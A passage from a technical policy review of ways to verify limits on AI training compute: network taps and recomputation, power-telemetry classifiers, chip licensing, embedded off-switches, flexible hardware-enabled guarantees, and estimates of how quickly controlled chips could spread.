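Cankaya describes how a verifier would use network taps to check what the permitted traffic contains. The operator first declares which models and programs its chips run. The taps record the time of each message and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the message changes. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the messages. Later the verifier selects some hashes at random, the operator supplies the matching messages, and trusted computers repeat the declared work. If the results differ by more than the method allows, the verifier has reason to suspect the declaration.

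A verifier could use such records to check that an operator runs only approved models, which counting bytes cannot show. MIRI expects that the evidence could show when each pass through a model ran and on which hardware.

This method requires somebody to handle the content. The fingerprints reveal little, but the sampled messages may include users' conversations, and repeating the work requires the model's weights. Lucid Computing therefore presents its link limit as a first phase, which governments could introduce before the two sides agree on a facility that both trust with weights and conversations. Cankaya proposes a passive splitter on the optical fibre, which would give the operator a copy of everything a tap sends to the verifier, so that the operator can check for leaks.

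Repeating the work exactly is also difficult. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, explains that chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A language model may then produce a different word, so that an honest operator's answer does not match. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

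In Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with 32 processor cores fingerprinted traffic at the full speed of a 400 Gb/s link when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but it could not keep up with the smallest packets. The DPU Amodo tested reached only about 162 Gb/s, so a device that is fast enough to limit traffic may be too slow to fingerprint it. A full-sized server on every link would take up a lot of space in a data centre. At full speed, with 9,000-byte packets and a 16-byte fingerprint for each, a single link would also produce nearly 8 TB of fingerprints a day. Taps on the slower links to the outside world would be much easier to build.

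A tap records only what crosses its cable, so an operator could do undeclared work inside a pod and store the results there. To prevent this, the verifier could require the operator to erase the pod's memory from time to time. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prove the erasure. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value, then has to return randomly chosen ones faster than it could recalculate them. Amodo estimates from tests with H200 chips that a wipe would take 43 minutes for a GB200 tray, or about a day if the tray's disks are included. One wipe a day without the disks would take up about 3% of the chips' working time.

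Operators might also hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused parts of packet headers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that a verifier can tolerate very slow leaks. At 5 kilobits per second, moving a model with 70 billion weights would take over three years, and exchanging gradients would be impractical. The same reasoning applies to a plain cap, which only needs to block fast signals.

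Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's own review of progress. The algorithms have advanced well, but Amodo rated the work on installing taps reliably, securing the recomputation servers and inspecting sites as "not on track". Nobody had begun attacking recomputation systematically. For now, a network cap is much closer to practical use than recomputation.

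### Recognising training from power and other signals

Inspectors could also try to recognise training from the physical behaviour of the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They used these readings to build a classifier that distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

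The classifier also mistook about 3% of the harmless samples for training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every 100,000 chips that were only serving users at any moment. A verifier could wait for repeated alarms or set a stricter threshold, but might then miss some real training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training workloads and retraining the classifier to detect them. In one disguise, they mixed training with up to twenty times as much inference. The previous round's classifier caught only about half of the attempts in that round. After they retrained it on other disguises, it caught 87 to 100% without having seen the disguise being tested. It did best on training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6%, though they never used more than eight chips. The hardest disguises to detect relied on knowing how the classifier worked, and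 it caught 43 to 87% of attempts that used new disguises of this kind.

These results are better than one might have expected after Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a state could fool many such methods, perhaps by accepting 20% slower training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is hard to hide partly because it needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and therefore more energy. But an inspector can use this comparison directly only if they know the number of tokens, since a chip running inference can use just as much energy by processing more of them.

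The readings contain no weights, conversations or training data, so collecting them poses little risk to privacy. It is also cheap, but an operator who controls the software could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that the chip would need protected counters and a way to sign their readings, so this facility-level measure would also need a chip-level control.

Measuring from outside avoids this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to measure electric current 10 million times per second. Using five-second recordings of undisguised work, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier had not seen before. The chip's weight updates were especially easy to recognise. The operator need not cooperate with the measurement itself, but somebody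 has to install and guard the probes.

Another approach, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), is to give the chip test calculations and measure how it performs. A chip busy with other work should run the tests more slowly or have less free memory. This could work even if neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy. However, the tests use computing power, and they show how busy a chip is more readily than what it is doing.

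Ansari warns that all such classification depends on training and inference continuing to look different. Reinforcement learning, which a link limit lets through, already consists mostly of inference, so a classifier may also struggle to recognise it as training.

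## Controls built into the chip

A fixed set caps bandwidth, as a slow cable does, so it is also less effective against training that communicates less. The other chip-level designs count or license the total operations a chip performs. Communicating less doesn't help against these designs, because the training run still needs at least as many operations.

### Offline licensing in firmware

The least demanding design needs no new hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out a version of offline licensing that a manufacturer could send to existing chips as a firmware update. The scheme works much like a prepaid electricity meter.

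A licence is a small file containing a licence number, the identity of one chip and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The firmware contains a matching public key, which can confirm the signature but not create one.

1. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory.
2. It checks the signature, the identity of the chip and the licence number, which must be higher than any the chip has used before. The owner therefore cannot write a licence, share one between chips or use one twice.
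3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and the firmware looks for another licence. Without one, the chip does no further computing.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last just under a week. Ansari reports that in RAND's version, a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its performance instead of stopping. It would then take a hundred expired chips to do the work of one licensed chip, so smuggling them would hardly be worthwhile.

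Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip is in use. The firmware also doesn't have to detect what the chip is being used for, which should make the update simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021.

But a licence that permits any kind of work cannot limit training in particular. At full speed, an H100 performs about 6 × 10^20 operations in 10^15 cycles, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least about 17,000 licences for 10^15 cycles each. A company that serves users with 17,000 H100s needs that many licences every week, and it could use a few weeks' worth for a forbidden training run instead. To prevent this through licences alone, a regulator would have to ration inference too.

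Offline licensing makes more sense as a way to turn chips off. A regulator could stop issuing licences for stolen or smuggled chips, or for all chips in an emergency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorisation for the more modest purpose of reducing the number of working smuggled chips, and does not expect it to be perfectly secure.

Much of the technology for these controls already exists. Intel sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence, a scheme it calls Intel On Demand. CNAS points out that similar features keep unauthorised apps off iPhones. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before starting and can reject older versions. Petrie infers from this that the chip has the main features that offline licensing needs, including some memory that an owner cannot easily rewrite.

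It is unclear how much of that memory is free. Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's electronic fuses, which can each be changed only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. A chip in this design also loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power, so every restart would use up another fuse. Or the chip could generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip would then need no record of old licences, but the operator could not restart it without the regulator's reply.

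Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences for a chip only after the chip produces signed proof that it has used its earlier ones.

### A fixed set enforced by the chip

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways chips could limit their own connections. In a fixed set, each chip checks for altered firmware and for chips added to its pod, and disables itself if it finds either. With an adjustable cap, a chip may connect to any authorised chips, up to a number that a regulator can later raise or lower.

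Chips in large data centres regularly fail, and an adjustable cap would make them easier to replace. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem for fixed sets of chips. However, a cap on each chip's partners doesn't necessarily limit the size of the cluster. Chips can average gradients in a ring, where each one passes data only to the next, so thousands of chips could train a model together even if each had only two partners. The cap would have to apply to the whole connected group, but a chip normally has information only about its direct neighbours.

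Encryption could restrict each chip to communicating with approved partners. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a procedure in which the operator first declares which chips will communicate. A small security processor with each chip requests approval for the connections from an outside authority. The processor then creates a random key, encrypts the chip's outgoing data with it and sends the key only to the approved partners. Any other chip that receives the data cannot read it. Because the authority has the plan of the whole cluster, it can count all the chips, not just each chip's neighbours.

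Encrypting this much data takes some work. Petrie and Aarne assume 75 operations per byte and apply this to all the traffic on an H100's fast links, which carry up to 900 GB/s:

(900 × 10^9) × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3% of the chip's computing power

Dedicated circuits could do this work without slowing the chip's other tasks. The H100 already has such circuits for its connection to the server's main processor, but not for the fast links between chips.

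A pod also has to exchange data with users, who have no approved chip, so a fixed set still needs a speed limit on traffic in and out of the pod. The usual proposal is 1 GB/s, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example. Its effect depends on whether it applies to the whole pod or to each chip. Standard training of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 131 GB/s in and out of a pod of 128 chips. A limit of 1 GB/s per chip would allow that pod 128 GB/s, which would barely slow the run. To keep a pod of 256 chips below 1 GB/s in total, each chip would have to be limited to about 4 MB/s, unless the chips could securely share the allowance.

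As with a cable, even a limit of 1 GB/s for the whole pod is too high to stop training that communicates less. If the manufacturer builds the limit into the silicon, nobody can tighten it after the sale, whereas inspectors can replace a cable.

Limiting only the fast links would also leave data another route off the chip, through the connection to the server's main processor, which can carry 128 GB/s and leads to the network. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises only a few devices could use them as bridges to carry averaged gradients between pods. Licensing is stronger in this respect because the attacker would have to defeat it on every chip.

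Ansari rates fixed sets enforced by the chips themselves as "speculative", the lowest of four categories of readiness, but considers limits imposed by outside equipment achievable in the near term. The H100 has the fast links that a pod needs, but no mechanism to restrict its traffic with chips outside the pod.

### Counting operations

A count of clock cycles shows how long a chip ran, but not how much arithmetic it did. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic on its links. Firmware could compare the count of floating-point operations with a maximum set by a licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several counters together. An owner who tampered with one would then have to keep it consistent with the others, and regulators could switch to another quantity if training came to depend on something else.

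The chip would sign each reported count with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The regulator could use the matching public key to confirm which chip the count came from, but the signature doesn't show that the count is right. Nvidia's counters help programmers find faults in their code, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering if the owner wants to cheat. They may be good enough for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate. For treaties, Ansari prefers a separate processor in a sealed enclosure.

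Some companies have begun with software, and Petrie and Aarne describe work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on trustworthy records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the server's main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the programs and data that the developer loads. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. The system can confirm the work a developer declares, but it can't stop the developer from running other software that keeps no such record.

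New circuits for counting operations are less advanced. In April 2026, Ansari still classified on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes.

### Adding up a training run

A regulator can tell little about the size of a training run from one chip's count of operations. In a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, each chip's count would look like twelve days of ordinary work. The regulator could add up the counts from every chip in the data centre, but the operator might claim that 80% of the work was inference, or that one long training run was several unrelated short ones.

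Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the security processor beside each chip keep a log of every chip whose work contributed to the data it holds, with the number of operations for each. When a chip sends a result to another chip, the log would go with it. The receiving processor would add any chips missing from its own log and, where both logs list the same chip, keep the higher number.

Keeping a separate number for each chip prevents double counting, as in this small example:

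| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | empty |
| A sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Chips exchange results at every step of training, so such errors would quickly make the total meaningless.

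Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the log for a million chips would be about 30 MB, which is tiny compared with a gradient of hundreds of gigabytes. The log would add a lot of data to short messages, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for a group of chips.

Data from outside the cluster has no log. An operator could save a half-trained model, restart the chips and load the model again as supposed training data, which would reset its operation count to zero. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose either that an auditor inspect the incoming data and confirm its origin, or that the system accept only data that has existed for some time. If a run had to stop at 10^26 operations and its results could not re-enter a cluster for three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which is more than two years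 of waiting.

They also suggest a delay of a few seconds to stop clusters from secretly training together. This would work against standard training, which exchanges gradients every few seconds, but it would barely slow a run that exchanges them every ten minutes.

The log can also miss some computation, because it includes only operations that could have influenced the data a chip has received. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may therefore omit discarded attempts at a problem. In reinforcement learning, a developer who keeps only the most successful attempts could leave much of the computation out of the total.

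### Embedded off-switches

An attacker who defeats the licence check in firmware can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes thousands of separate checks in the silicon. Each is a small circuit, called a security block, that also performs a task the chip needs. For example, a block could do some of the chip's additions, or send packets of data left or right depending on the first digit of their address. An attacker would have to disable the checks in most of the blocks without disrupting those tasks.

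Each block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip starts. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the owner sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. After confirming the signature, the block increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip's results become useless.

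The random number makes reusing a licence pointless, so the main design doesn't need the scarce fuses that a firmware version might use up. The chip also stops by default, because if it ran until it received a shutdown signal, the owner could block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio.

The checks take up little room. Most of a block consists of the circuit that confirms signatures, which engineers have built with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

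10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

This estimate assumes that transistors in the blocks take up about as much space as the chip's other transistors. It leaves out the circuits that carry random numbers and licences around the chip, but even if these doubled the total, the result would be only 1%.

The number of licences is a bigger burden. If every block needs two licences a day, a data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. Ordinary servers could produce these, but they would need constant access to a key that can unlock every chip.

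The secret key used to issue licences is the main weakness of Petrie's design. Petrie would build the matching public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody, not even the regulator, can replace it. A thief who obtained the secret key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop working for good. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

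Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in each chip, in case one has a hidden flaw. Some blocks might use no cryptography and instead share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. Each licence would have to contain 50 of these bits, chosen at random by the block. A hundred monthly licences would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker who had kept them all would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence. Trying all 34 million combinations at one per second could take about a year.

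Compact signature circuits and random number generators already exist, but Petrie's paper presents only a design. Like offline licensing, embedded off-switches restrict all use of a chip, so they don't distinguish a forbidden training run from inference. They do make the limit harder to remove than offline licensing does.

### FlexHEG: a sealed processor with changeable rules

The most demanding proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would let governments decide later what to limit. David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, developed the original idea. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the chip, even with highly sophisticated tampering. It also requires that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

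A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that observes what the AI chip does and can block it. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the processor and the AI chip, which either shows evidence of tampering or reacts to it by erasing secret keys or disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough if governments only want to verify past use. To guarantee how chips will be used in future, the enclosure must be able to disable the chip.

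In one proposal, the preferred design is an interlock, which places the guarantee processor on the path that data takes in and out of the AI chip. The processor could then encrypt, count or stop the data without relying on the chip's internal workings being secure. The closer the interlock is to the chip's core, the faster it has to be. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB/s with its memory and 900 GB/s with neighbouring chips, but only 128 GB/s with the rest of the server. The network card is therefore a promising place for the interlock, and Amazon already uses its network cards as a security barrier between customers. But an interlock there would miss traffic that stays on the fast links, unless the enclosure contained all the chips that those links connect.

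Ansari's main concerns are that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has established how much passing all data through it would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne aim for an added cost of 1 to 2% in normal circumstances, and consider 5% acceptable if regulations require the system.

The guarantee processor could also check the chip's arithmetic. The developer's software would declare each operation, such as the multiplication of two tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor that could keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100. If it repeated one result in 192 and the developer could not predict which, falsifying 1,000 results would have about a 0.5% chance of going undetected.

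### Receipts and rules

This checking produces a receipt, a signed statement of what work a chip did and on which data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, explain how guarantee processors could combine receipts. If three chips contributed to a model, the processors could add up their receipts to get a total for the model, then issue a simpler receipt stating only that the total is below a threshold. A rival government would learn that the developer had kept to the limit, but not how large the model was or how the developer trained it.

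Receipts could also help show what a developer has not done. If the receipts for permitted work and the chips' idle time together account for a data centre's full capacity, none was left for a secret training run. This works only if the regulator has a complete list of the chips.

A flexHEG could enforce a limit as well as report on it. Before a chip combined two intermediate results, its guarantee processor would add up the operations behind them and block the step if the total exceeded the ceiling. The same hardware could enforce a fixed set by withholding keys from chips outside the pod, or require a licence only for large runs. Licensing only large runs would avoid the main drawback of ordinary offline licensing, which is that the licence a company needs to serve its users also allows it to train a forbidden model.

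To change a rule, the authorities would send new firmware, which the guarantee processor would accept only if it carried enough signatures. If five governments held keys and four had to sign, no government could tighten or remove the limit alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small adjustments than for a new system.

Owners might not install firmware that contains a stricter rule. The chip could therefore require a new licence every few months, and each licence could specify the oldest firmware version it works with. With three-month licences, an owner with no extra licences saved up could ignore a new rule for at most three months. Shorter licences would bring changes into force sooner but create more work for operators.

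This would give the people who sign updates a lot of power, since they could also impose rules unrelated to dangerous training. Petrie and colleagues discuss a permanent minimum, a set of uses that no later update could take away. For instance, a chip without a valid licence might still work in a small pod with a slow connection to the outside. But if someone found a flaw in that minimum, the authorities could not force owners to install a fix.

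### How much a flexHEG could check

Dalrymple originally envisioned a flexHEG that would check every rule automatically and send nothing to any authority, so no government would need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. A guarantee processor can count operations, but it cannot determine whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. Governments also could not justify relying on a new device without inspecting it. They would need a register of chips and occasional visits, so flexHEGs would still require some of the outside checks that facility-level measures rely on.

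A limit on total operations is one of the easier rules to automate, but developers could get around it by training several models separately, each below the ceiling and for a different kind of question, and then sending each user's question to the most suitable one. The models would exchange almost no data during training, so the guarantee processors could not easily detect that they were parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single model trained with the same total number of operations, and suggest setting the ceiling lower to allow for this.

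Rival governments would also have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial security designs are good enough, because chip companies are in a hurry and customers can rarely judge how secure a chip is. One of their alternatives is to give each chip two guarantee processors, made by opposing blocs, and to lock the device if the processors' outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to let anyone cheat. The second processor might raise the added cost from perhaps 5% to 10%.

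Work on prototypes has started with much simpler devices. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a project to build a proof of concept from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The project did not aim to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could measure power use in detail, which can help to identify a chip's work but falls far short of a verified count of operations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that outside researchers would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working flexHEG for leading AI chips. Even that version would not meet the memo's first requirement, because its enclosure would show tampering but not destroy the chip in response.

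## How long each measure takes to reach most AI chips

Before a measure can cover most of the world's AI computing power, engineers have to develop it, and companies have to produce and install it. If it works only in new chips, those chips also have to make up most of the computing power in use. A finished flexHEG, for example, would do nothing about the millions of AI chips already in data centres. Limits on the links between pods avoid the wait for new chips because they work with whatever chips a data centre has. Firmware updates also avoid this wait.

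### The published estimates

The quickest measure to deploy is a program that reports network traffic, like the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran on their four chips. It reads counters that network cards already have, so a small team could probably write a version for another data centre in weeks. Operators could then install it like any other software. But an operator can falsify its readings, and adding hardware to prevent this would take much longer.

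Link limits need physical devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that companies could design, build and install verification hardware outside the AI chip in perhaps as little as several months. Such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could make them together in an older factory, where each side can check the other's work. A plain speed limiter is simpler than most of the hardware the report considers, so installing it at the first sites in less than a year seems plausible.

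How long it takes to cover most of the world's chips depends mainly on labour. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would make about 200,000 pods of 100 chips. If a crew could fit and check the limiters on five pods a day, 200 crews would need about 200 working days. Five pods a day is a guess, but if the work went more slowly, governments could train more crews. They would also have to find the pods, which is easier because a few companies own most of them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

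Some facility-level measures are slower. Harack and colleagues' main scheme is meant to show what a data centre computed. Like Cankaya's taps, it relies on fingerprints of network traffic, but the operator would later send the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would test whether the work followed the rules, without revealing the data to either side.

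Harack and colleagues think that governments could verify rules for data centres in this way "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Their overview of possible agreements is slightly more cautious, listing the regulation of data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious work. They also say that many questions remain about how much it would cost and how long it would take to install the network devices on a large scale. On the other hand, they deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that the scheme must not reveal.

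The usual estimate for hardened chips comes from CNAS, which said in January 2024 that adding adequate physical security to AI chips would take 18 months to four years if leading chip companies took on the work. Ansari also cites the CNAS report as estimating that these chips would take a further four years to become sufficiently widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years.

The years in CNAS's estimate run from when the companies start work. If they had started when the estimate was published, the fastest schedule would have ended in mid-2025, yet in April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering and off-switches as needing research and development. The estimate may also leave out time spent waiting for a new chip generation. Epoch AI's sales data show Nvidia's H100 first selling in the third quarter of 2022 and its successor, the B200, in the last quarter of 2024. A security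 design that just misses one generation might have to wait about two years for the next, unless the manufacturer revises a chip it is already selling.

Ansari rates how close each measure is to working in practice but gives no dates. The ratings follow the technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale used by engineers. Ansari rates external limits on links as near-term (levels 4 to 6), meaning they need engineering but no basic research, and limits that the chips enforce themselves as speculative (level 1), meaning they are a concept without a clear path to a product. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more conservative rating where sources disagreed.

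The lowest rating is fair for a chip that has to recognise the members of its pod, but seems too pessimistic for a simple cap on link speed. Nvidia was selling the A800, an A100 with slower links, in the same quarter as the American export rule that prompted it.

| Measure | Development and installation | Wait for new chips to replace old ones | Evidence for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-reporting software | Weeks for a first version | None | Rough guess; a trial on four chips showed that the software works |
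| Limits on links between pods | Several months to a year for the first sites | None | Expert judgement |
| Network fingerprints and a neutral data centre | A few years, perhaps five | None | Expert judgement |
| Licensing through firmware | Up to a year for a weak version | None | Expert judgement |
| Hardened chips | 18 months to 4 years, plus any wait for a new generation | About 4 years | Expert judgement; sales data help to check the replacement time |

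None of these times comes from a trial installation in a large data centre. Prototypes such as Amodo's limiter on a network processor show that a device can work, but not how quickly factories could make 200,000 of them. The evidence for the replacement time is much better, because companies report a good deal about how many chips they sell.

### How fast new chips replace old ones

Suppose that every AI chip sold after a certain date has a built-in control. If total computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires a chip, the share of computing power without the control after t years is:

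share without the control = 1 / g^t

With growth of 2.5 times a year, old chips provide 40% of computing power after one year, 16% after two and 2.6% after four. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth in total computing power per year | Old chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (a sharp slowdown) | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 2.3 times (Nvidia chips, 2019 to 2024) | 43% | 19% | 3.6% |
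| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 3.3 times (all major designers, from 2022 to the start of 2026) | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |

The latest estimate is also about 2.5 times a year, but it measures growth in new sales, while the formula needs growth in the computing power of all installed chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown at this rate since 2024. It put the rate for 2023 at roughly six times a year and found some signs of a further slowdown, though these were not statistically significant.

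Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, which is a starting point for a rough count of installed chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI also estimates that the total tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were added that year. If annual sales then multiply by 2.5 each year, companies add 25 million in 2026 and 62.5 million in 2027. The next table assumes that every chip sold from January 2027 has the control.

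| End of year | Total in millions of H100-equivalents | Share sold before 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 100% |
| 2027 | 103 | 39% |
| 2028 | 259 | 15% |
| 2029 | 649 | 6% |
| 2030 | 1,626 | 2.5% |

The percentages are almost the same as in the simple calculation, because a total made up mostly of recent sales soon grows at the same rate as sales. This count implies that the total grows by a factor of about 2.7 during 2026, close to the annual growth factor of 2.6 that Epoch AI reported for computing capacity in November. The last rows of the table are much less certain, because they would require the industry to add nearly a billion H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, and nobody knows whether it will have the money, factories or electricity for that.

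Past replacements have been nearly as quick as the formula predicts. According to Epoch AI, Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, rose from 3% of the computing power of all Nvidia's installed AI chips in early 2023 to 59% five quarters later. The previous generation, Ampere, rose from 4% to 59%, also in five quarters. With growth of 2.3 times a year, the formula gives 65% after five quarters. A new generation is likely to spread a little more slowly than the formula predicts because the manufacturer keeps selling the old one for a while. A law could avoid that delay by banning the sale of chips without the control.

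Allowing four years for hardened chips to spread looks cautious. At current growth, they would provide 84% of computing power after two years and 97% after four. The 84% share would be enough to slow the industry as a whole, but not to stop a determined government that had kept its old chips.

Replacement also takes longer if only some manufacturers add the control. If chips with the control make up a fraction f of new computing power, their share of the total after t years is:

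share with the control = f × (1 − 1 / g^t)

Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia alone added the control and kept that share of sales, controlled chips would provide about 50% of computing power after two years and 58% after four. Their share could never exceed Nvidia's.

These shares measure computing power, but inspectors have to deal with individual chips. Old chips make up a larger share of the number of chips than of computing power, because new chips are more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, for instance, the number of AI chips that Broadcom shipped for Google rose by about 65%, while their combined computing power doubled.

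### The old chips that remain

Old chips can remain installed even as their share of computing power falls. Between early 2023 and the end of 2024, Ampere chips fell from 86% to 21% of Nvidia's installed computing power, but Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power fell by only about 2%. Their share shrank because companies installed many newer chips.

The same would happen with chips that lack a control. The 40 million H100-equivalents in the example would make up only 2.5% of the total in 2030, but they could do just as much work as in 2026. One per cent of them is the equivalent of 400,000 H100s. If each performs 400 trillion operations per second, as in the earlier estimate for a pod, they can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week:

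10^26 / (400,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 625,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

By 2030, leading developers might train models with far more computing power than this, so the old chips would probably fall behind. But a treaty with a fixed FLOP limit is meant to stop such runs whatever the leaders do, and for that purpose the number of uncontrolled chips matters more than their share.

Slower development therefore leaves more chips uncontrolled. If companies started work in January 2027 and needed 18 months, the stock of uncontrolled chips would grow from 40 million to about 160 million H100-equivalents before the first hardened chip went on sale. If they needed four years, it would reach 1.6 billion. In both cases hardened chips would make up 84% of computing power two years after their launch, so a government that looked only at the share would miss the tenfold difference in the stock of uncontrolled chips.

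Old chips eventually wear out or become too expensive to run. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's AI chips are likely to last three to six years. In the example, companies bought most of the old stock in 2026, so they would retire much of it between 2029 and 2032. Retirement therefore makes little difference in the first two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirement out of its totals for a similar reason, since the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. An owner who wanted to keep uncontrolled chips for a secret project could also run them for longer than a business would.

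Replacing existing chips requires making new ones, which some governments may want to stop. Ansari describes satellite images and electricity records as ways to verify that chip factories have closed. Closing the factories would be a powerful way to limit training, but the chips already in use would remain 100% of the supply until they broke down. Governments could control those chips only through firmware, equipment fitted later or limits on the data centre. If factories were instead allowed to make hardened chips, but only to replace those that wore out, the change would take roughly one chip lifetime, or three to six years.

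A narrower ban might work better. Governments could stop the sale of uncontrolled chips during the 18 months of development and allow sales again once the hardened version was ready. If sales then resumed at the 2026 rate of 25 million H100-equivalents a year, old chips would still provide 44% of computing power two years later, compared with 16% without the ban. But they would total 40 million H100-equivalents instead of 160 million. The industry would fight hard to avoid 18 months without new AI chips.

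### Firmware and retrofits

Controls on the chip are slow to introduce when they need new silicon. Firmware updates don't need it, so Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a weak form of offline licensing within a year. CNAS's plan for a gradual introduction also starts with firmware, using an update to add early operating licences to exported chips. The next chips would show visible traces of tampering, and later generations would aim to prevent it altogether. CNAS thought that developing and introducing its proposals would most likely take years, or months in the most optimistic case.

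In the example, chips sold in 2025 and 2026 provide 35 of the 40 million H100-equivalents, so companies could cover nearly 90% of computing power by writing firmware updates for only those two years' models. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sell most of these chips, and each would need to write and test its own version. The chips' owners would then have to install the updates, and those who wanted to keep their chips unrestricted would have a strong reason not to.

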